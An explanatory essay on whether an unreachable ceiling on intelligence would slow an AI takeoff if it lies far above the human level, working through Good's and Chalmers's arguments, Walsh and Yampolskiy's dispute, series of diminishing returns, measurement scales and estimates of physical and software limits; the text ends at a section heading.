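# Does an unreachable ceiling on intelligence matter for AI takeoff if it lies far above the human level?

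## The question and the argument behind it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) that would occur if AI systems built better AI systems, which built better ones in turn. Critics have long argued that this process can't run forever, because physics, mathematics or the nature of intelligence must set some limit, and self-improving systems must slow down as they near it. A common reply is that this limit doesn't matter if it lies far enough above the human level, because AI will have far surpassed people before the slowdown begins. This reply combines several separate claims, some of which have much better evidence than others.

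### From Good's argument to takeoff

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good therefore concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make."

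In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned this passage into a step-by-step argument. It starts with the first AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Because this AI is more intelligent than its creator, it can build a more intelligent system than its creator could, so it builds a successor that surpasses it by at least as much as it surpassed its creator. The successor does the same, and enough such steps lead to superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Disasters, a deliberate halt or lack of interest could interrupt the sequence, but he sets these "defeaters" aside.

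The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He grants that one might reasonably doubt that this holds for all possible systems and all the way to infinity. But the argument only needs it to hold for a limited number of steps, such as 100, provided those steps are enough to reach superintelligence. If each system were 10% more intelligent than its maker, 49 steps would multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold, and the conclusion would stand even if the thesis failed at the fiftieth. The same reasoning applies to a limit on intelligence that lies far above the human level.

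Good's argument, read this way, is about whether AI will pass far beyond humans. How long that takes is a further matter. The usual word for the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above humans is takeoff, and the speed of a takeoff is simply the time the passage takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), sorted takeoffs into slow ones that last decades or centuries, moderate ones that last months or years, and fast ones that are over in minutes, hours or days. Bostrom also proposed a simple equation for thinking about them:

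rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ resistance to improvement

Bostrom calls the effort "optimization power", which counts the skill of the work as well as its amount, and he calls the resistance "recalcitrance". While people do the research, the effort depends on their number, skill and resources. Once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, the effort grows as the AI becomes more capable. Suppose effort is proportional to ability. If resistance stays constant, ability grows exponentially, and each doubling takes as long as the one before. If resistance rises in proportion to ability, it cancels the growth in effort, so ability grows linearly and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If resistance rises faster than ability, growth is slower still.

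The equation gives no predictions until someone fills in its two terms, but it helps sort the dispute. Good's argument is about the effort, which increases when the machine contributes to it, while most objections are about the resistance. The equation can also represent an ultimate limit, as a level of ability at which the resistance becomes infinite.

### How much AI research AI now does

For half a century after Good wrote, people did all the work of improving AI. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) pointed out that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, had transformed speech recognition and computer vision but had not improved itself, and that every improvement to its algorithms had come from people.

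That observation no longer holds. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, as 杨 reported in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. Claude "leads" when people give high-level instructions and supervise while it does most of the work in between. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the tasks, but did not work with full autonomy in any of them.

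The share of research done by AI doesn't show how much faster the research is going, though. A company could hand a quarter of its research to AI and move no faster if the AI took over only parts that weren't causing delays. Better evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers. Faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

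These numbers are uncertain. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Still, even the low figures describe Good's loop in operation, with AI adding to the effort that goes into the next AI. They don't show whether resistance is rising. A faster pace means that effort divided by resistance has gone up, but resistance may well be rising too, with effort growing faster for now.

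Another question is whether the self-improvement loop is recursive. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of the field by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), separates the system that gets better from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes, evaluates them and applies the ones it selects. An improver with a fixed strategy can produce a series of better systems without getting better at improving them. The survey calls self-improvement recursive when the improver is itself among the things that improve. Liu and colleagues stress that gains in a system's capabilities do not prove gains in its ability to produce further gains. Whether Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds is therefore also a practical problem for engineers.

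### Walsh and Yampolskiy on limits

In 2016, Walsh expected AI to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years. But he disputes the idea of a runaway, in which a machine able to redesign itself would grow exponentially in intelligence and soon exceed people by orders of magnitude. He gives six arguments. First, speed alone is not intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster will still not play chess. Second, the human level is no special tipping point. Third, skill at a task is different from skill at getting better at tasks. Fourth, returns diminish. Fifth, intelligence has limits. Sixth, some problems will stay intractable or undecidable for any ordinary computer, however much it improves.

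The fifth of these concerns limits. Nothing can accelerate past the speed of light, and nobody can know a particle's position and momentum together with complete accuracy. Any thinking machine will be subject to such laws, although Walsh allows that the limits on an electronic or quantum machine are probably much higher than the biological and chemical limits on a brain. He adds that limits can also emerge from complexity. His example is Dunbar's number, a correlation between brain size and group size in primates which implies that a human can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Intelligence is also complex, so it may have a limit of this kind, which nobody could derive from the laws of physics. Walsh concedes that there is no reason to think human intelligence is at or near this limit, but he also sees little reason to think such limits are "necessarily far beyond our own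 intelligence."

Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, answered Walsh point by point in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), although he had published much the same list of obstacles himself in 2015. His list included the physical bounds on computation, and also games such as checkers, which have been completely solved, so no further improvement in play is possible. He still accepts that the limits are real, but writes that they "may be far beyond our capacity to get to them in practice", in which case they will not affect whether machine intelligence appears to us to be exploding. He also accepts that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but argues that a system need not solve them to count as superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

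Yampolskiy hedges this reply with "may" and ends by calling it an open question whether self-improving systems would ever meet the limit. He adds two supporting considerations that are weaker than the reply itself. The constants of physics might be changing, perhaps faster than intelligence improves, and a traveller at the speed of light in an expanding universe would still never reach an edge. Both concern limits that move away as one approaches, but a fixed limit is enough for the reply to hold, provided it is far off.

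Chalmers had made the same point with more conviction seven years earlier. He was discussing the "speed explosion", an idea he traces to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and quotes in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 version. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once AI systems do the research, the first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings in four years. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinitely many doublings, but says that human processing is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so speed and intelligence might still go far beyond human capacity in a relatively short time.

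Neither Walsh nor Yampolskiy disputes that there are limits, but they disagree about who has the burden of proof. Walsh thinks that anyone who predicts a runaway must give a reason to think the limits are distant, and that no one has done so. Yampolskiy puts the burden on those who cite the limits as an argument against a runaway, who would need to give a reason to think the limits are close. Neither estimates where the limits lie, and without an estimate, the existence of a limit doesn't support either side.

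### The reply in four premises

To go further one has to pin the reply down, and some letters help. Let H be the human level, meaning the ability of the best humans, and set it to 1. Let S be the level at which a system counts as far beyond humans, and set it to 100. Chalmers uses the same multiple when he needs a figure for superintelligence, and like his it is an illustration, since nobody has a scale on which to measure a system as 100 times more able than a person. The choice of scale matters, too. Walsh observes that exponential growth becomes a straight line if one measures intelligence by its logarithm, and Chalmers admits that his own argument will fail on some rescaled measures, so that it is of interest only for measures that fit our intuitive sense of far greater intelligence. Finally, let K be the ceiling: a level of ability that a system can approach but not pass. The reply then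 comes to this:

1. There is a ceiling, K, and the effort that further improvement takes grows without bound as a system nears it.
2. K lies far above the human level, H.
3. The ceiling slows progress only slightly until a system is close to K.
4. What matters for takeoff is the passage from H to S.

Therefore, the ceiling makes no practical difference to takeoff.

If all four hold, the conclusion follows. Write A for ability, E for effort and R for resistance. By Bostrom's equation ability grows at the rate E/R, so a small step upward, dA, takes a time of (R/E)dA, and the whole takeoff takes

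T = ∫ (R/E) dA, for A from H to S.

If two worlds are alike except that one has a ceiling at K and the other has none, their takeoffs last about equally long. The ceiling can lengthen takeoff only by raising R somewhere between H and S, because the sum covers only that part of the climb. That whole stretch lies far below K, where the ceiling hardly raises R. Progress in the world with the ceiling eventually slows, as the critic predicted, but only after takeoff is over.

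The argument works only if "far above the human level" in the second premise also means far above S. A ceiling at 150 would be far above humans, but a system that reached 100 would already be two-thirds of the way to it, and the ceiling would probably have slowed its progress. If we set a higher level for what counts as far beyond humans, the ceiling must be higher too.

The argument also shows only that takeoff with a distant ceiling takes about as long as takeoff without one. If the climb from H to S would take a century with no ceiling, it would take about a century with a distant one, so the reply can be correct even if nothing like an explosion occurs. People who use the reply often conclude from "the ceiling will not slow it down" that "it will be fast", but the premises don't support that second claim.

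Critics of the intelligence explosion disagree about which premise to reject. Few of them dispute that a ceiling exists, since their own argument starts from it. The people most likely to reject the first premise are optimists who think ability has no upper bound and people who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that could have one. Solved games raise a different problem for the premise, because a program that plays checkers perfectly has reached the highest possible level of play with a finite amount of work.

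In his argument from limits, Walsh disputes the second premise, which concerns how far away the ceiling is. A bolder objection could be that humans are already at or near the top. Chalmers considers this objection and a subtler one, that humans are at a local peak, where better designs are possible but not easy to reach from here. He finds neither very plausible. A third objection places the ceiling on what intelligence can achieve rather than on intelligence itself. On this view, a system might keep getting more intelligent but find that the problems worth solving are either already within human reach or beyond anyone's.

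Some people expect diminishing returns from early on. Walsh is one of them, and he cites Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, who held that a "complexity brake" slows science down as it goes deeper. Whether this view contradicts the third premise depends on why improvement gets harder. If a ceiling slows progress even at levels far below it, the third premise is false. But if improvement gets harder for reasons unrelated to a ceiling, for instance because researchers find the easy ideas first, all four premises can be true and takeoff can still be slow. Walsh and Yampolskiy argue over this point with two number series. The steps shrink in both, but only one has a finite total.

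The fourth premise is a judgement about what is important, so one can reject it without making any prediction. Someone who wants to know what AI will finally be capable of has reason to care about the ceiling, however long progress takes. Chalmers raises a related worry about whether the passage from H to S is the right thing to watch. He says people care about particular capacities, such as the capacity to do science, make weapons or be happy, and these will explode only to the extent that they correlate with whatever capacity is amplifying itself. He thinks such a correlation is more likely for science than for happiness.

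Some critics can accept the whole argument about the ceiling and still expect a takeoff that lasts for decades. They say that experiments, chip factories and long training runs take time no matter who is in charge of them, so each cycle of AI improvement has a minimum length.

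## Limits that can be approached but never reached

The first premise of the reply describes a ceiling that a system can keep getting closer to without passing. The best-known example is the speed of light. An object with mass can reach any lower speed with a finite amount of energy, but the energy required grows without bound as the object nears light speed. Reaching 90% of light speed takes about 1.3 times the energy equivalent of the object's own mass (mc²), reaching 99% takes 6.1 times, and reaching 99.9% takes 21 times. Beyond that, each additional nine in the percentage multiplies the energy by a little over three. Accelerating one kilogram to 99.9% of light speed takes slightly more energy than the whole world uses in a day.

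A ceiling on ability can work the same way. Let C(A) be the total effort needed to raise a system from the human level to level A. The ceiling K is infinitely hard to reach if C(A) is finite for every A below K but grows without bound as A approaches K.

This is slightly stricter than the first premise, which concerns only the effort needed for the next bit of improvement. That effort can grow without bound while the total stays finite. Suppose the remaining gap below the ceiling is x, which starts at 1. If each unit of progress takes 1/x units of effort, closing the gap completely takes infinite effort. If it takes 1/√x units, the effort per unit of progress still grows without bound near the ceiling, but closing the gap takes only 2 units of effort in total, so the system reaches the ceiling. The difference hardly matters for takeoff, because takeoff ends at S, which is well below K according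 to the reply.

Some limits are easy to reach. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagines a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe games. Several strategies never lose, programs can learn them by playing against themselves, and nobody can play more intelligently than that, however fast computers become. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. That search is finite but far too large to carry out, so in practice chess programs only get closer to the limit. Hutter thinks there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player. A level of ability can therefore require a finite amount of computation and still be out of reach, because nobody could ever carry out that much.

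For intelligence in general, the closest thing to the speed of light is the highest score on a measure that Hutter devised with Shane Legg. An agent's score, between 0 and 1, is its expected performance averaged over all the environments it might face, with simpler environments counting for more. An idealised agent called AIXI gets the highest score, but no computer, however powerful, can run it. Real machines could come closer and closer to AIXI's score without ever equalling it.

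The reply depends on the limit being far above the human level, and it works equally well whether or not the limit can be reached. If perfect play in some very rich game were reachable and a thousand times better than the best human play, it would leave just as much room for takeoff as an unreachable ceiling at the same height. Tic-tac-toe leaves no such room because perfect play lies at the human level, and this would still be true if machines could only approach perfect play.

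### Ceilings that shrinking steps create

The speed of light limits a rocket whatever engine it has. A self-improving system can also have a limit that comes from its own way of improving, if its gains shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. In that case, more capable systems may still be possible, but this one never reaches their level.

Chalmers gives an example in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The product 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … never exceeds 1.214, so the system improves forever but stays less than 21.4% above its starting level. It is already 19.9% above that level after four generations.

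Walsh gives a similar example in which each generation improves by half the last change, and he writes that the system "will never get beyond doubling its overall intelligence." That assumes the first gain is half the starting level, so the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If the first gain is d times the starting level, the limit is 1 + 2d, so a first gain of 10% gives a limit of 1.2 and a first gain of 100% gives a limit of 3. To get past 100 times its starting level, the system would need a first gain nearly 50 times that level.

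If the starting level is human, the ceiling in these examples is 1.2 or 2, so the second premise is false. A defender of the reply can't answer that the limit is far off, since these ceilings are close to the human level.

But neither Chalmers nor Walsh offers the halving as a measurement, and the result depends heavily on it. If each percentage gain were instead 98% of the one before (10%, 9.8%, 9.6% and so on), the limit would be about 131 times the starting level. The system would reach 100 times that level after 144 generations, compared with 49 if the gains stayed at 10%. So a system can far surpass humans even if its returns diminish at every step.

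In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes two reasons why self-improvement might level off. A system might have little left to improve as it approaches some form of perfection, or its growing size or complexity might make further improvement too difficult. The second problem could stop progress well short of the optimum. Unlike a limit set by physics, it might be avoidable with a different design.

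Chalmers distinguishes "hill-climbing", which improves a design by gradual steps, from "hill-leaping", in which a designer sees a promising but distant area among the possible designs and jumps straight to it. A good leap can start a new series of gains to which the old limit no longer applies. But leaps may have diminishing returns too. If each new approach brings half the improvement of the last, the total improvement from leaps is also finite.

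### Growth with no limit can be too slow to matter

Yampolskiy answers Walsh by pointing out that the terms of the infinite series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … shrink towards zero, yet their sum eventually passes any finite number. He is right to correct Walsh on this point, since diminishing returns need not create a ceiling.

The harmonic series (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...) has no upper limit, but it grows too slowly to be a reason to expect a takeoff. The sum passes 5 after 83 terms and 10 after 12,367. After that, raising the sum by 1 takes about 2.7 times as many terms, so passing 100 takes about 1.5 × 10⁴³. At a billion generations a second, a system that improved in this way would need more than 30 quadrillion times the present age of the universe to become a hundred times as able as it was at first. At one generation a year, it would be about five times as able after a century.

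So a system can have no ceiling and still never take off, if each generation takes a fixed time. Ord proves that if the generations got shorter fast enough, even gains of 1/n would carry ability past every finite level by a definite date. Growth can also be slow when the gains don't shrink. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy points out that a savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially without ever causing a "wealth explosion". At that rate, the deposit would take 463 years to grow a hundredfold. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar calculation for intelligence. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2% growth a year, but 20 years if intelligence doubled every two years.

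Yampolskiy's fractions produce much faster growth if one reads them as percentages, which is how Chalmers states his. If the gains are 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and so on, each applied to the level the system has already reached, ability is multiplied by 2, then 3/2, then 4/3, then 5/4. Most of these numbers cancel, so a system that starts at 1 reaches n + 1 after n generations. It reaches 100 in 99 generations instead of 10⁴³, because a gain of 1/50 is now a fiftieth of the current level rather than a fixed amount. Anyone comparing two series of diminishing returns therefore needs to know whether the gains are amounts or proportions.

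| Gains in successive generations, from a starting level of 1 | Limit | Generations needed to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | none | 49 |
| 100%, 50%, 33%, 25%, … | none | 99 |
| 10%, 9.8%, 9.6%, … (each 98% of the last) | about 131 | 144 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … of the starting level | none | about 1.5 × 10⁴³ |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … of the starting level | 2 | never |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … | about 1.21 | never |

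The pattern with a limit at 131 is slower than one of the two patterns with no limit and faster than the other, which takes vastly longer to reach 100. This supports part of the reply, since a ceiling above S need not prevent a takeoff. But it also means that the absence of a ceiling is not evidence that a takeoff will happen.

### Chalmers's restriction to finitely many generations

Chalmers argues by induction, with each system as the premise for the next, and avoids infinite series. Let AI₁ be the first AI more intelligent than any human, AI₀ its creator, and δ the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s. Every later system must exceed its maker by at least the same ratio. If each AIₙ creates an AIₙ₊₁, then after n generations intelligence is at least δⁿ times that of AI₀, which amounts to superintelligence for large enough n.

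The weak point is the claim that every AIₙ has a successor of this kind. A ceiling anywhere would make that false, so Chalmers requires only k steps, enough to reach superintelligence. For a hundredfold increase, k is log 100 / log δ, or 49 for steps of 10%. He also requires the claim to hold for only one size of step and one class of systems, provided people can build a first member of that class and each member can build the next.

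This is the most exact form of the claim that a distant limit is harmless, because it measures the distance in generations. If each generation improves by 10%, a ceiling at 10,000 leaves room for 96 generations, nearly twice as many as the takeoff needs. A ceiling at 150 leaves room for 52, only three more than it needs, and the last few systems would have to make full 10% gains while very close to the ceiling.

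Under the restriction, improvement does not have to continue forever. But the restriction gives no reason to think that the first 49 steps will happen, and shrinking steps can end the sequence almost at once. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, raised this case in a symposium on Chalmers's paper, calling the argument unsound because a series of exponentially shrinking increases will reach a limit. Chalmers replied in 2012 that McDermott had overlooked the definitions, which require each system to surpass its maker by at least δ.

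Chalmers is right that McDermott's series doesn't undermine the inference, but it is still a good objection to the premise that each system has a successor. Suppose AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than its creator but can build something only 5% more intelligent than itself. By definition, what it builds is not an AI₂, so the sequence stops after one step and the premise is false.

Chalmers more or less accepts this. He calls the proportionality thesis the key issue and says the success of his arguments may depend largely on it and on the structure of the space of possible intelligences. He was mildly disappointed that no commentator focused on the thesis. The cybernetician Francis Heylighen also expected an explosion to slow to a convergence, but his reason was that the AI would lack values, which need a rich environment to develop. Chalmers replies that an AI with such an environment would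 not face this obstacle.

Chalmers supports the thesis by appealing to differences between people. He suggests that Alan Turing's advantage in design ability over an average person was fairly small, but that it made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. If anything, Chalmers thinks, a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would lead to an increase of more than 10% in the next generation.

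Chalmers discusses a comparison that a teacher suggested after a talk at Berkeley. A superteacher would be one who surpasses every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers says it is far from clear that a teacher who is 10% better can turn out pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain may make diminishing returns inevitable. A defender of Good can reply that designing machines is different because a machine's capacity isn't fixed in the same way. That may well be true, but it needs evidence about machines. The form of Good's argument doesn't provide that evidence, since the argument about teachers has the same form.

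Thorstad objects that Chalmers's evidence is local. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, the argument gives evidence that the proportionality thesis is correct at some points in time, but the singularity hypothesis requires it to be true at any time. This overstates the requirement, because the argument is restricted to k generations and the thesis can fail after that without harming it. A weaker objection still holds, because the argument requires 49 steps in a row and the comparison with Turing supports perhaps one or two, all within the human range.

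Thorstad also gives an example of how badly a few steps can mislead. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, at times perhaps faster than exponentially. According to a famous model published in 1960, it would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. That would make the whole rise since 1900 about sevenfold, and someone who had seen only the first half of it would have had no idea that it would level off.

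The number of steps needed depends on the threshold. Thorstad notes that some advocates of the hypothesis require a system at least two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. Reaching that takes between 49 and 73 steps of 10%. Others would accept a lower threshold. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong version and much easier to defend. If a system ten times as able as the best humans is worrying enough, only 25 steps are needed, and the concern holds even if the ceiling is correspondingly lower.

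### How far is "far above human"?

All these multiples depend on how intelligence is measured, and the choice of scale can change the answer. Chalmers concedes that his argument can fail on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a system starts at human level, with an ability of 1, and improves by 10% in each of 49 generations, ending up more than a hundred times as able as a human. If it is scored instead by 1 plus the natural logarithm of its ability, humans still score 1, but the finished system scores about 5.7. The first generation now raises the score by 9.5% and the last by under 2%, so the returns diminish even though the system is the same.

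This also applies to measures in common use. Ord points out that Elo scores, the usual ratings for chess players, are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players gives the odds that one beats the other. A player rated 3,600 has odds of 100 to 1 against a player rated 2,800. The first player is therefore 100 times as strong on the basic measure but has a rating only 29% higher, and that percentage means little because the zero point of Elo ratings is arbitrary. People looking at the same games may say that chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially, depending on which measure they use.

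Taking logarithms can make a ceiling look nearer, but it can't create or remove one, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound. Ord calls two measures "similar" when they are related in this way, and shows that other pairs are not. One of his examples is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system can work before it makes a mistake. This can go to infinity as the system's reliability, the percentage of answers it gets right, approaches 100%.

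Which of the reply's premises fails depends on how performance is measured. Suppose the best humans get 99% of some set of tasks right, and a machine gets 99.99% right. If we measure reliability, the machine is only about 1% better than the humans, and the ceiling is at 100%, so no machine could ever be far above the human level and the second premise is false. If we count failures instead, the humans make one mistake in every 100 tasks and the machine makes one in every 10,000. The first premise is then false, because the machine is at exactly S, a hundred times the human level, and there is no ceiling above it.

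Hutter discusses the same transformation for chess programs. If I is a program's intelligence on a scale where perfect play scores 1, then 1/(1 − I) rises to infinity as I approaches 1. (If I is reliability instead, 1/(1 − I) is the average number of tasks per failure.) He finds the original scale more plausible, because a program that scores 1 seems a thousand times as intelligent as one that scores 0.001, not infinitely more. But for intelligence in general, he allows that a tiny difference in score might decide which of two agents survives or gains power, as a split second can decide a race.

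Even the speed of light is a ceiling only on some scales. A spacecraft that goes from 90% to 99.9% of light speed gets 11% faster by the clocks at home. But time on board slows down, so the distance the crew cover in each year by their own clocks goes up almost elevenfold, from about 2 light years to 22, and it has no upper limit. The ceiling on speed therefore matters to someone at home who wants to know when the craft will arrive, but not to a crew wondering how far they can get before they die, as long as they have the fuel.

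Thinking speed raises the same problem. At the start of his argument, Chalmers assumes that intelligence and speed are independent, so that a system doesn't become more intelligent just by running faster. In the 2012 reply he falls back on speed. Even if humans are close to the limits of what better algorithms could achieve, he says, a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. That may be true, but on his original measure, which excludes speed, the being would be close to the human level.

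Placing a ceiling "far above human" therefore requires a scale, and the human level, the threshold and the ceiling must all be measured on the same one. On Hutter and Legg's scale from 0 to 1, a system can score a hundred times higher than humans only if humans score below 0.01. Chalmers defines superintelligence as a system as far beyond the best human as that human is beyond a mouse, which is easier to satisfy on this scale. If the gaps are measured by subtraction and the mouse scores close to 0, humans need only score below about one half. Nobody knows the human score. Hutter doubts that people are already near-optimal at achieving their goals, but says he can't rule it out.

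The scale should also measure something that matters for the argument. Thorstad is suspicious of very large multiples, such as the claim that the intelligence of artificial agents has grown by a factor of 33 million in 50 years. He asks what notion of intelligence could make such a claim true and still support the conclusions its advocates want to draw. Calculations per second may well have grown that much, but it doesn't follow that machines became 33 million times better at designing their successors.

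Ord gives a similar warning about METR's time horizon, a widely used measure that rates AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. The horizon behaves rather like a mean time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark, but the system might still learn less efficiently than a human or be less creative.

Whether a ceiling lies above a particular system doesn't depend on the scale used to measure intelligence, as long as the scale keeps systems in the same order from less to more able. Neither does the number of months or years it takes to get from one particular system to another. A multiple of human intelligence does depend on the scale, so it is safer to define the threshold S by what a system at that level can do. For example, S could be the level at which a system can do in a day the AI research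 that would take the human staff of a leading laboratory a year. The second premise then becomes the claim that physics and software leave room for such systems and for far more able ones. That claim doesn't depend on the scale either, provided "far more able" is also defined by what the systems could do.

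## How much room physics and software leave above human ability

If the threshold S is a level at which a system can do certain things, the reply's second premise requires that machines can draw on far more resources than a human brain does, and that those extra resources let them do more. The first condition is easier to estimate because resources have units. Forecasters usually count them as effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Halving the computation needed for a result raises effective compute as much as doubling the number of chips.

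Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how far effective compute could grow if laws, politics and other human obstacles did not limit it. Forethought calls it a rough research note and has limited confidence in the methods. The estimate covers three kinds of growth, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Basis of the estimate |
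|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 | Comparison with human learning |
| Better chips | about 6 | Minimum energy of computation |
| More chips, powered on Earth | about 5 | Sunlight reaching the Earth |
| More chips, powered from space | about 9 more | All the Sun's output |

Because the factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add. Software alone gives 12 orders of magnitude, software and better chips give 18, and all three factors together give 23 on Earth or 32 with the whole output of the Sun. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that in recent years a thousandfold increase in effective compute has been enough for one GPT generation, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Software alone would leave room for four more such steps.

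### Twelve orders of magnitude from software

The software estimate starts from the human brain, which is commonly guessed to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. Forethought estimates that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10²⁹ operations, assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If an operation in GPT-6 is worth as much as one in a brain, people learn with 100,000 times less computation, and software would have to improve by five orders of magnitude just to match them.

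The rest comes from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which estimates that a learner could be four to ten orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain. People spend little of their lives on focused study, much of their teaching material is poor, and the brain takes in very little data for its size. Evolution also found the brain's algorithms by blind search under biological constraints. Adding the five orders of magnitude needed to match the brain gives a range of nine to fifteen, with a midpoint of twelve.

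OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but it stopped publishing the training compute of its main models with GPT-4, so outsiders can only estimate how accurate the guess of 10²⁹ operations was. It looks high, because at Forethought's figure of 10¹³ operations per joule, a one-gigawatt data centre running its chips at a third of their peak speed would need about a year to perform that many. If GPT-6 took 10²⁸, the gap between it and the brain is four orders of magnitude instead of five. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the next term of the sum, which could be anything from four to ten.

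The assumption that the two kinds of operation are worth the same is weaker. GPT-6 has read far more than any person could and can work in hundreds of fields, so its training gave it more than one human education, and some of the apparent waste was useful. But people learn new things from far fewer examples than language models need. Nobody has a good way to weigh these two differences against each other.

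One can also check the total by calculating how much computation training would then need. If software improved by twelve orders of magnitude, training a system as able as GPT-6 would take 10¹⁷ operations, which a brain performs in under two minutes. At the top of the range, fifteen orders of magnitude, it would take a tenth of a second of brain time. It is hard to believe that anything could gain expert knowledge of hundreds of fields with so little computation. The low end, nine orders of magnitude, comes to about 28 hours of brain time, which is less implausible.

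That check may not be a fair test of the estimate, though. Better software can reduce the compute needed for an existing level of ability, or it can make a higher level possible with the same compute. The reduction has a limit, since even the best learner needs some compute to take in the facts. There is no such obvious limit on how much more a good method could achieve with 10²⁹ operations than today's methods do. Takeoff depends on gains at the higher levels, but the comparison with the brain measures savings at the human level, and there is very little data for converting one into the other.

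### Reasons to expect less from software

Past efficiency gains support forecasters who assume a lower maximum. When Davidson and Houlden made their estimate, the largest well-documented gain in training efficiency at a fixed level of performance was about a hundredfold, over roughly three years. Twelve orders of magnitude would require six such gains in a row. Transistors have come closer, with their cost falling by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. But transistors started out far worse than anything in nature, while most of the gains in the software estimate go beyond the brain.

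*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that programmers such as John Carmack, famous for the graphics of early computer games, rather quickly reached the best software that each new generation of hardware allowed. If AI is similar, most of the room for improvement lies in hardware. One weakness of the comparison is that a games programmer knows exactly what picture the machine should draw and only has to make it draw faster, whereas nobody knows what the best learning algorithm looks like.

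Modelling a different quantity can also give a lower maximum. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases the takeoff in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) mainly on "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. Choosing well can help only so much, because nobody can do better than to pick the best available experiment every time, and someone still has to run it. The group's definition of superintelligence also requires little room above human ability. A system qualifies if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. A ceiling could be many orders of magnitude below Forethought's and still be well above that level.

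Davidson and Houlden's most optimistic values for the separate factors multiply to about fourteen orders of magnitude beyond the brain, but the two researchers cut this to ten because it seemed extreme and some of the factors might overlap. According to the reply to critics in the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the uncertainty about the limits is much wider than the range in the model, and a week of research and expert interviews could improve the estimate substantially. So twelve is best read as the middle of a very wide range, in which five would not be surprising.

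### Landauer's limit and the room in chips

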